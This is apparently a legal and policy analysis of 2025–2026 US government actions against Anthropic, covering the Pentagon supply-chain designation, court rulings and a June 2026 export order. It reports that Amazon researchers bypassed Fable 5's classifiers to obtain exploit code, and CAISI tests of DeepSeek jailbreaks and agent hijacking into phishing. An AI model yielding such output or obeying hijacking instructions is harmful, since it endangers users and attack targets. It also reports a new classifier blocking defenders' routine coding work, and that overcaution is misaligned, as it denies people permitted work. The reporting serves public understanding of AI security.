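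That changed in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted to use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

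At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Formal letters followed on 4 March. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), they relied on section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

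Section 3252 lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Congress passed the original version in 2010, out of concern that global supply chains left the military open to attack. The 2018 Act gives federal agencies a similar power over the information technology they buy. Neither statute lets the government stop a company from selling to the public, so Claude would have remained available to ordinary customers even under a valid designation.

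A senior Pentagon official argued in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic was a risk because it might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and because the model was a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The official also cited Anthropic's insistence on its terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, the official emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

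### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges under the 2018 Act must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. This left Anthropic unable to sign new defence contracts but free to keep working for other agencies, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

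Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. By then, nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic could not change the model, switch it off or see the prompts, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, but argued that the difference was that the government did not trust Anthropic.

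The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It had to find that no less intrusive measure, such as choosing another supplier, was reasonably available, but nothing in its files showed that it had considered one. Section 3252 gave Hegseth no power over other agencies' purchases or over contractors' unrelated business. Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond first. Anthropic lost its claim that the President had exceeded his authority.

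On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The 2018 Act defines the risk more broadly than section 3252, covering "any person" rather than "an adversary". It includes anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product in order to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress was thinking of hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that neither "manipulate" nor "deny" implies a bad motive, and that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case.

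Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic could build these limits into the next version before delivering it, so the theory does not depend on a backdoor. But the Pentagon could test that version and decline to buy it, so it is hard to see why it needed to do more. The government's lawyer had argued that the government needed to act quickly.

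In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the Act concerns deliberate subversion through deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk if it is able and willing to enforce limits on its product that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Trained refusals and classifiers are limits of that kind, so a developer that strengthened them to meet one agency's safety standards could give another agency grounds to exclude it.

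On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

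The two rulings partly disagree about deference to the Pentagon, but they also interpret different definitions, so both could stand. Together they suggest that a security power is harder to use when the target is American. Lin thought Congress had left the usual hearing out of section 3252 because it expected to deal with foreign adversaries, who mostly lack due process rights. Anthropic has those rights, as well as a right to criticise the government. Officials who want to exclude an American model for weak safeguards would have a stronger case if they first measured the weakness, applied the same test to competing models and gave the developer a chance to reply. They did none of this in Anthropic's case. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the dispute led some to suspect the government of targeting Anthropic again with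 the June export order.

### What CAISI measured in Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published a comparison of Chinese and American models that comes closer to the evidence a regulator would need. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 capability and security benchmarks. It ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own cloud servers, so DeepSeek could not watch the tests or change the models during them.

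In one test, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, while the American models complied with 8%. CAISI also tested whether malicious instructions could divert an AI agent from its user's task, for example to send phishing emails. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on the American models.

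A gap of that size is unlikely to be chance, and a regulator could reasonably conclude that R1-0528's own training gave it little protection against a well-known attack. The 8% is weaker evidence that the American models were safe. It is a combined figure, so it does not show whether each model would pass a limit of, say, 10%. It also comes from a common technique, and an attacker who tries many techniques will usually do better.

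The comparison also mixes models with services. CAISI ran R1-0528 without an outside classifier, but could reach closed models such as GPT-5 only through their developers, who may have been filtering requests. The test therefore does not show how R1-0528 would perform on Amazon's cloud if Amazon added a good classifier. A regulator would have to test Amazon's version before deciding whether to let Amazon offer it. CAISI's result would be more useful for deciding whether anyone should publish the weights.

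CAISI has continued to test Chinese models. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models in capability. Such comparisons help a regulator judge how much damage a jailbreak could do, but they provide little evidence of how easy the jailbreak would be.

CAISI's test of agent hijacking may be the most useful under existing law. An outsider who hijacks an agency's AI agent arguably "manipulates" its operation, in the words of the 2018 Act. On the D.C. Circuit's broad reading, an agency could perhaps exclude a product because outsiders can hijack it too easily, and justify the decision with a test like CAISI's. No court has considered this argument, and such an exclusion would protect only the government's own systems.

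### When customers can download the model

If the Commerce Department let American clouds offer R1 only behind an approved classifier, Amazon could comply without DeepSeek's help, just as the Pentagon and its contractors can run Claude without Anthropic's help. The requirement would protect businesses that want a convenient service and stop casual users from getting harmful answers through those clouds.

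A customer who disliked the classifier could download R1 and run it on machines rented from the same cloud. To stop this, the department would have to make hosts look for R1 among their customers' files. A host that was allowed to look could recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. The host could instead compare the weights or the model's answers with the original, though this would be slower, less certain and much more intrusive.

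The department would also have to decide how much someone can change R1 before it becomes a different model. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version that it had retrained to answer questions the original censored. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. A ban on technology that DeepSeek designed would probably cover Perplexity's version, since most of the work was DeepSeek's. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a Meta model that a third company had trained on R1's answers. A narrow definition would be easy to evade, while a broad one could include models with only a distant connection to China.

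The smaller versions of the model are even easier to move out of the cloud, and some run on a laptop. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a server with several expensive chips, so fewer people can run it at home. But people can rent such a server abroad, where the department has little power over the host. The order could in principle apply to an American who uses a banned model on a private computer, but officials would rarely find out.

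A duty on hosts is therefore least effective against people planning serious attacks, who worry governments most. They have a strong reason to leave a filtered service and may need only one private copy of a model. Hosts have some influence over attackers who need the largest models, because those are expensive to run, but that influence shrinks as hardware gets cheaper and small models improve. A safety test before publication would catch the problem earlier, but the Commerce Department cannot make DeepSeek take one, since DeepSeek can publish its weights from China without selling anything in the United States.

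## June 2026: the Commerce Department takes two models offline

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic added a safeguard and government specialists tested it. The US government can evidently get a hosted model taken offline within hours. It is less clear whether the government also set a safety standard, because officials did not publish what they required.

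### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offers it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Fable 5 is for general use, and its classifiers block cybersecurity requests that might help an attacker. Anthropic released both on 9 June.

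Some officials already distrusted Anthropic for reasons beyond its dispute with the Pentagon. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

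Within two days of the release, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its classifiers. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

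On 12 June, officials pressed Anthropic for hours to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. It required a licence for any export of the models, including deemed exports to foreigners inside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 pm, both models were offline.

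Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details, and the company had to infer that the jailbreak was the reason for it. Lawyers disagree about whether export law covers the use of a hosted model.

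### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Under the order, a Canadian engineer working in Boston needed a licence just as a user in Beijing did. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. An internet address or a credit card may show roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship. Anthropic could in theory have asked for passports, but it could not have checked them for hundreds of millions of users in one evening.

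Business accounts made the problem worse, because an American company that holds an account may have foreign staff. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, according to Mayer Brown.

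Lutnick seems to have wanted a complete shutdown. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official who said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick after reading the letter and realising that the models would have to go offline. According to the official, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The only source is one anonymous official, but the account comes from the government's side and does not flatter the government. If the account is true, the department used a rule about foreigners to stop Americans from using an American product, which it probably could not have ordered directly under an export law.

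The order added little protection against users in China, because Anthropic already blocked access from there. It mainly affected Americans, foreigners living in the United States and people in allied countries.

### Two accounts of the same bypass

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that he wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. Officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and he had refused. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a White House official said that the NSA had been consulted on Amazon's findings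 and that officials felt they had "proof".

Anthropic described a narrow bypass that had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. By then it had also reviewed a written report it believed was the basis for the order.

The accounts agree that Amodei did not promise to withdraw Fable 5, but they differ on whether he had been told enough to make that decision. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, he asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that officials told Politico the controls were a last resort. Nearly everything known about these calls comes from people on one side or the other, many of them anonymous.

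Semafor reported that the White House issued the order partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak. If it was an important reason for the order, a better classifier on Fable 5 would not have addressed it.

It is also unclear what the government knew before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment, though this account, too, comes only from the company's side. If it is accurate, the testers either missed the weakness or did not think it should block the release.

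### What other models could do

Anthropic tested whether eight other models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, those that could find the same vulnerabilities included Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those vulnerabilities. The other five were GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so the demonstration cannot have required much skill.

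These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because a technique that works on an easy piece of software might also work on a hard one, where Fable 5 could do things that Haiku cannot. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but both the tests and this conclusion are Anthropic's own.

Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line with what's actually in the research report", because the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask. She also signed an open letter urging the department to lift the controls. The letter had more than 40 signatures on 14 June and nearly 150 two days later, according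 to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter. He told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that officials were apparently alarmed that Fable 5 could write a "proof of concept", which is code that shows a vulnerability is real. Attackers can build on such code, but defenders use it to decide what to fix. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack.

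The signatories had no part in the dispute, though many probably wanted to use the models in their work. Moussouris had read Amazon's report, but it is unclear how many of the signatories had.

The Center for AI Safety, in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, made the best case for taking the finding seriously. It argued that if Fable 5's safeguards were easy to jailbreak, the model might pose the kind of national security risk that leads governments to intervene with other technologies. A weak safeguard matters more on a more dangerous model, even if the first bypass unlocks something trivial.

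Accounts differ on how easily people could jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours on its safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. CNAS points out that, according to Anthropic's own technical documentation, Britain's AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. CNAS does not call that jailbreak universal, so both statements may be true. They suggest that a skilled team could get some forbidden answers from Fable 5 fairly quickly.

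### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many outside experts considered impossible. Reddie (2026) warned in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that requiring perfect control might rule out useful frontier models. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that, without guardrails that nobody could bypass, a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy" might resolve the matter.

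The department let Mythos 5 return before Fable 5, though it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick could change it "at any time", Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Officials could control the risk from Mythos 5 by choosing who used it. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safety depended much more on which requests it would refuse.

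Anthropic's engineers at first argued that they had already solved the problem with Fable 5. CAISI and the NSA disagreed and asked for further changes, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. The heads of several agencies then gave their approval one by one. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

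Anthropic describes the testing more favorably, saying that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have thought this about the safeguards as a whole and still wanted one weakness fixed. But if it thought the old safeguards were that strong, the shutdown is harder to justify. Both descriptions of CAISI's view come from parties other than CAISI.

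The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris complained in July about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". The gain in security may have been small. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which had reproduced Amazon's results in Anthropic's own tests, so for those examples the fix mainly changed which Claude model answered.

### Whether this was a safety standard

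For Anthropic, the result resembled a minimum safety requirement. Government testers rejected one version of the safeguards and accepted another, and the public could not use the model in between. The department lifted the controls but may bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

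Officials did not give other developers a maximum success rate for jailbreaks or identify the capabilities that a jailbreak must not unlock. The 99% figure comes from Anthropic's description of its repair, and nobody has said whether 95% would have been enough. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard.

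An administration official had told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell below the level Mythos had set. This is a reason to treat Fable 5 differently from GPT-5.5, even if both can find the same simple flaws. The argument would be more convincing if the government had defined that level and published how each model compared. Without that comparison, a competitor can't tell whether its next model will need approval.

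Anthropic also had little time to respond, because officials contacted it and issued the order on the same day, before the two sides had agreed on what the bypass could do. Defense One (2026) reports that the open letter asked for "appropriate time given to remediate" and for the government to intervene only as far as public safety required. A short deadline would make sense if attackers were already using a dangerous technique, but officials did not publicly present evidence that they were.

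Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not require their agreement. Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said that the government makes its own assessments of such models, which he attributed to CAISI. The government has not published the assessment behind the order. Lutnick's letter came about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent.

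Anthropic got the order lifted by negotiating with the department that had issued it. A published standard would have given the company a basis for challenging the order, for instance by asking an independent laboratory to repeat a failed test.

### Customers of other clouds and users abroad

Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic, but customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost it too, and they waited longer to get it back. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a business could switch to Opus 4.8 if its work did not depend on Fable 5's greater abilities.

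Foreign companies in Project Glasswing, which had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own software, waited even longer to regain access because the relief of 26 June covered only American organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve them after 30 June, but it was still coordinating with the government on when to restore their access. Axios reported on 3 July that it remained unclear when and how allied countries would get the models. The government therefore kept some influence over foreign access after its legal controls had ended, presumably because Anthropic did not want to provoke another order.

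### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic announced four commitments when the controls ended:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give the government early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response.
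- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic also promised that a team would watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it began working with other companies on a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. None of the four commitments sets a pass mark or lets the government veto a release. Lutnick's letter recorded similar but vaguer promises, such as working "diligently" with the government on protocols for present and future models. It is unclear whether breaking one of the public commitments would count as a failure under the letter.

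The threat of another order makes these promises less voluntary than they sound. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

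## Does export law reach the use of a hosted model?

American export law covers a model's weights but probably not the ordinary use of a hosted model. The Commerce Department has a better argument that the law covers certain harmful answers, which may themselves be exports when a foreigner receives them. No court appears to have decided either point, because the department withdrew its June order to Anthropic 18 days after issuing it.

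In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Both apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The Commerce Department therefore needed to show that the model was an item under the EAR and that letting a foreigner use it was an export.

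### The model and its weights

Weights are information needed to run a model, so they fit the definition of technology in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021) fairly well. Rozenshtein (2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. If Anthropic sent a copy of Fable 5 to a data centre in Toronto, it would be exporting an item. If it gave the weights to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco who was not a permanent resident, that would probably be a deemed export.

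Lutnick's letter named the models rather than their weights. Mayer Brown thinks this was the first time the department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and notes that Lutnick did not identify any item the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. The department could reply that a model consists of weights and the software that runs them, so naming the model covers both. That seems reasonable, but it is much harder to show that a user of a hosted model receives either one.

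### What a user receives

Using the model from abroad would count as an export if it sent an item out of the United States, and a foreigner's use inside the country would count if it released technology or source code. In either case, a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer but, as the Harvard Law Review points out, never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS had taken much the same view of cloud software since 2009.

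The department's best reply is that, under ECRA, an export "includes" these things, so the list may be incomplete. BIS also says that its general rules on scope describe how far it has used its legal authority, not the limits of that authority. BIS could perhaps write a new rule that treats remote use as an export.

But BIS had not written such a rule by June, and an agency normally has to follow its existing rules until it changes them. Under BIS's definition, a release occurs only when a foreigner receives technology or source code, including by using a password or similar "access information" to obtain it. A Claude customer's password does not give access to the model's weights.

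### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who asks a model a very large number of questions can use the answers to train another model, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have done this to Claude. A piece in the Harvard Law Review predicts that the department will argue that access to a model therefore amounts to a release of its technology.

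The essay responds by comparing hosted models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can derive source code from object code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make answering a question a release.

The comparison has limits. The object-code exception applies only to foreigners inside the United States, and sending object code abroad is still an export. A distilled model may also be more useful to a rival than reconstructed source code. But someone with object code has a complete working copy of the program, whereas distillation uses only a model's answers and does not reveal the original weights.

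Distillation is also a poor reason for an order as broad as Lutnick's. A lawyer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to check a contract is not copying the model. BIS could have required Anthropic to limit how many questions a foreign customer asks, or to look for suspicious patterns, but the order required a licence even for a single question.

### Harmful answers as exports

Rozenshtein suggests that the model's answers may themselves be technology. If a user in another country gets Fable 5 to explain how to develop a hacking tool on the control list, the company has sent controlled information abroad, and it should not matter whether a person or a model wrote it. BIS left this possibility open in 2014, when it said users of cloud software might receive exports of technology. The theory avoids the dispute over release because the user clearly receives the answer.

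If a model's controlled answers count as exports, jailbreaks also matter under export law. A developer whose classifiers block every controlled answer makes no exports of this kind, but one with weak classifiers may be making unlicensed exports every day. Rozenshtein concludes that the department would have to defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were not good enough.

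The letter does not fit this theory well. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers. It also objects that an answer nobody has received is at most "potential access", which BIS has said is not a release. Most answers are also about uncontrolled subjects such as cooking, contracts and ordinary programming. Banning all of them to stop a few is hard to reconcile with ECRA's policy of using export controls "only to the extent necessary". A licence requirement for certain kinds of answer would be easier to defend.

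The EAR's exclusion for published material would exempt some harmful answers from export control. Anthropic says the flaws in Amazon's report were already public. However, new code for exploiting a known flaw might still be controlled. Harvard Law Review says the exclusion could also give Anthropic a "plausible out" for the models themselves, because it covers widely disseminated software. That seems doubtful for a hosted model like Fable 5, since customers could use it but could not obtain a copy.

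The exclusion works better as a reply to the government. If using Fable 5 counts as receiving it, Anthropic had already made it available to the public. The department could answer that Anthropic blocked users in China and never offered Mythos 5 to the general public.

### A rule about military intelligence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its military-intelligence controls in January 2021, in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). Under *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, BIS can tell a company that "specific exports" need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military intelligence service. These restrictions cover the services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and of heavily restricted countries such as Iran and North Korea.

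The department can argue that diversion may happen anywhere. For example, a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account in Canada, or a Canadian company could pass on the model's answers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

This does not mean that BIS may require a licence for every foreigner. The section's list of countries would mean little if BIS could use the section against Canadian developers of legal software. Just Security notes that BIS's letters about chips usually concern dealings with particular customers. BIS also reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so a Canadian engineer would face the same presumption as a Chinese intelligence bureau. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, points out that any American could have asked Fable 5 a question and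 forwarded the answer abroad.

ECRA also contains a power better suited to hosted models. It requires the President to control Americans' activities relating to foreign military intelligence services, whether or not an item crosses a border. BIS could presumably use this power to stop American developers from serving those agencies, but not to keep a model from other users.

### What interim controls require

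Interim controls under section 4817 apply to technology that the government has "identified". The departments involved must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would work. The process must also include a public comment period.

Little public evidence suggests that the government did this for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The head of BIS said that other departments had not reviewed the order. BIS could point to its 2018 request for comments, but that request covered only broad categories such as artificial intelligence.

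The department's best argument is that an interim control would be of little use in an emergency if BIS first had to wait months for comments. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* explains that ECRA also leaves "emerging" and "foundational" undefined. A judge would therefore have little basis for saying that an advanced model was neither. But Congress tied interim controls to technology already identified. Even if the department won this argument, it would still need to show that remote use was an export.

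### Sanctions law and the exemption for information

The government could instead try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the basis for most American sanctions. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1702. Presidential authorities*, a President who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can restrict dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The Treasury could probably forbid Anthropic to serve a particular Chinese company, or perhaps anyone in Russia. It would be harder to describe a foreign threat that justified cutting off Canadians. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

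IEEPA also exempts "information or informational materials" in any format, including publications, films and news feeds. A model's answers closely resemble information. ECRA contains the same exemption, since sections 4813(b) and 4817(b)(4) prevent BIS from controlling what IEEPA exempts, although Harvard Law Review describes it as a limit that the EAR lack.

If courts read the exemption literally, it could undo much of export law, since a missile blueprint is also information. Congress avoided this by excluding material that was "otherwise controlled for export" under two sections of an older export statute. It repealed those sections in 2018. *OFAC IEEPA ECRA*, a commentary on sanctions law, discusses how the repeal may affect the exemption. A court would probably still allow controls on technical information, because otherwise Congress would have disabled much of the new export law in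 the same Act that created it.

The department could also argue that a model is a tool rather than a publication. President Clinton took this approach to encryption software in a 1996 order reprinted in the U.S. Code. He wanted controls on the software because of its "functional capacity", whatever information it might contain. This reasoning suits weights and perhaps working attack code. It is less convincing for a written explanation, so the exemption is a particular problem for the theory that harmful answers are exports.

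### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle much of the dispute by giving BIS power over remote use. On 12 January 2026, the House passed a bill that would do this by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the activities ECRA controls. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network, to an item in another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Model weights on a server are probably an item, so the definition would seem to cover a foreigner using Fable 5 from Boston as well as Beijing. BIS could require a licence by public rule or by notifying an individual company.

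The House bill would not have supported every part of the June letter. It does not amend section 4817, so interim controls on emerging technologies would still apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers. It also extends ECRA's exemption for informational materials to remote access.

The sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting advanced American chips. The Senate version mentions remote access for training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). That wording fits renting chips to train a model more closely than it fits asking a finished model a question.

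The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The current bill was before the Senate Banking Committee in March 2026, and the advocacy group FDD Action was still promoting it on 25 June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Opponents of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacked power over remote use. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train models remotely on American chips. His office's press release, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), makes only the weaker claim that ECRA does not "explicitly address" such access. But legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt, and BIS's opinions on cloud software are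 better evidence of what the law meant before June.

### What a court could review

People who object to a federal agency's decision usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside decisions that are arbitrary or poorly explained. ECRA exempts most of what BIS does from that Act. A developer would therefore have trouble winning just by showing that BIS had ignored evidence or treated a competitor more leniently.

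A court could still hear a constitutional claim, or a claim that BIS had no power to act. The second kind rarely succeeds. The Supreme Court called it "essentially a Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), because the challenger must show that the agency went entirely beyond its powers and broke a specific prohibition in a statute. ECRA's ban on controlling informational materials might be such a prohibition. A challenger who showed only that BIS lacks a clear power over remote use might still lose.

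Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. That should help a challenger, but the Court relied largely on a section of the Administrative Procedure Act that does not apply to BIS's work under ECRA. The Commerce Department could therefore argue that the old approach survives for export controls.

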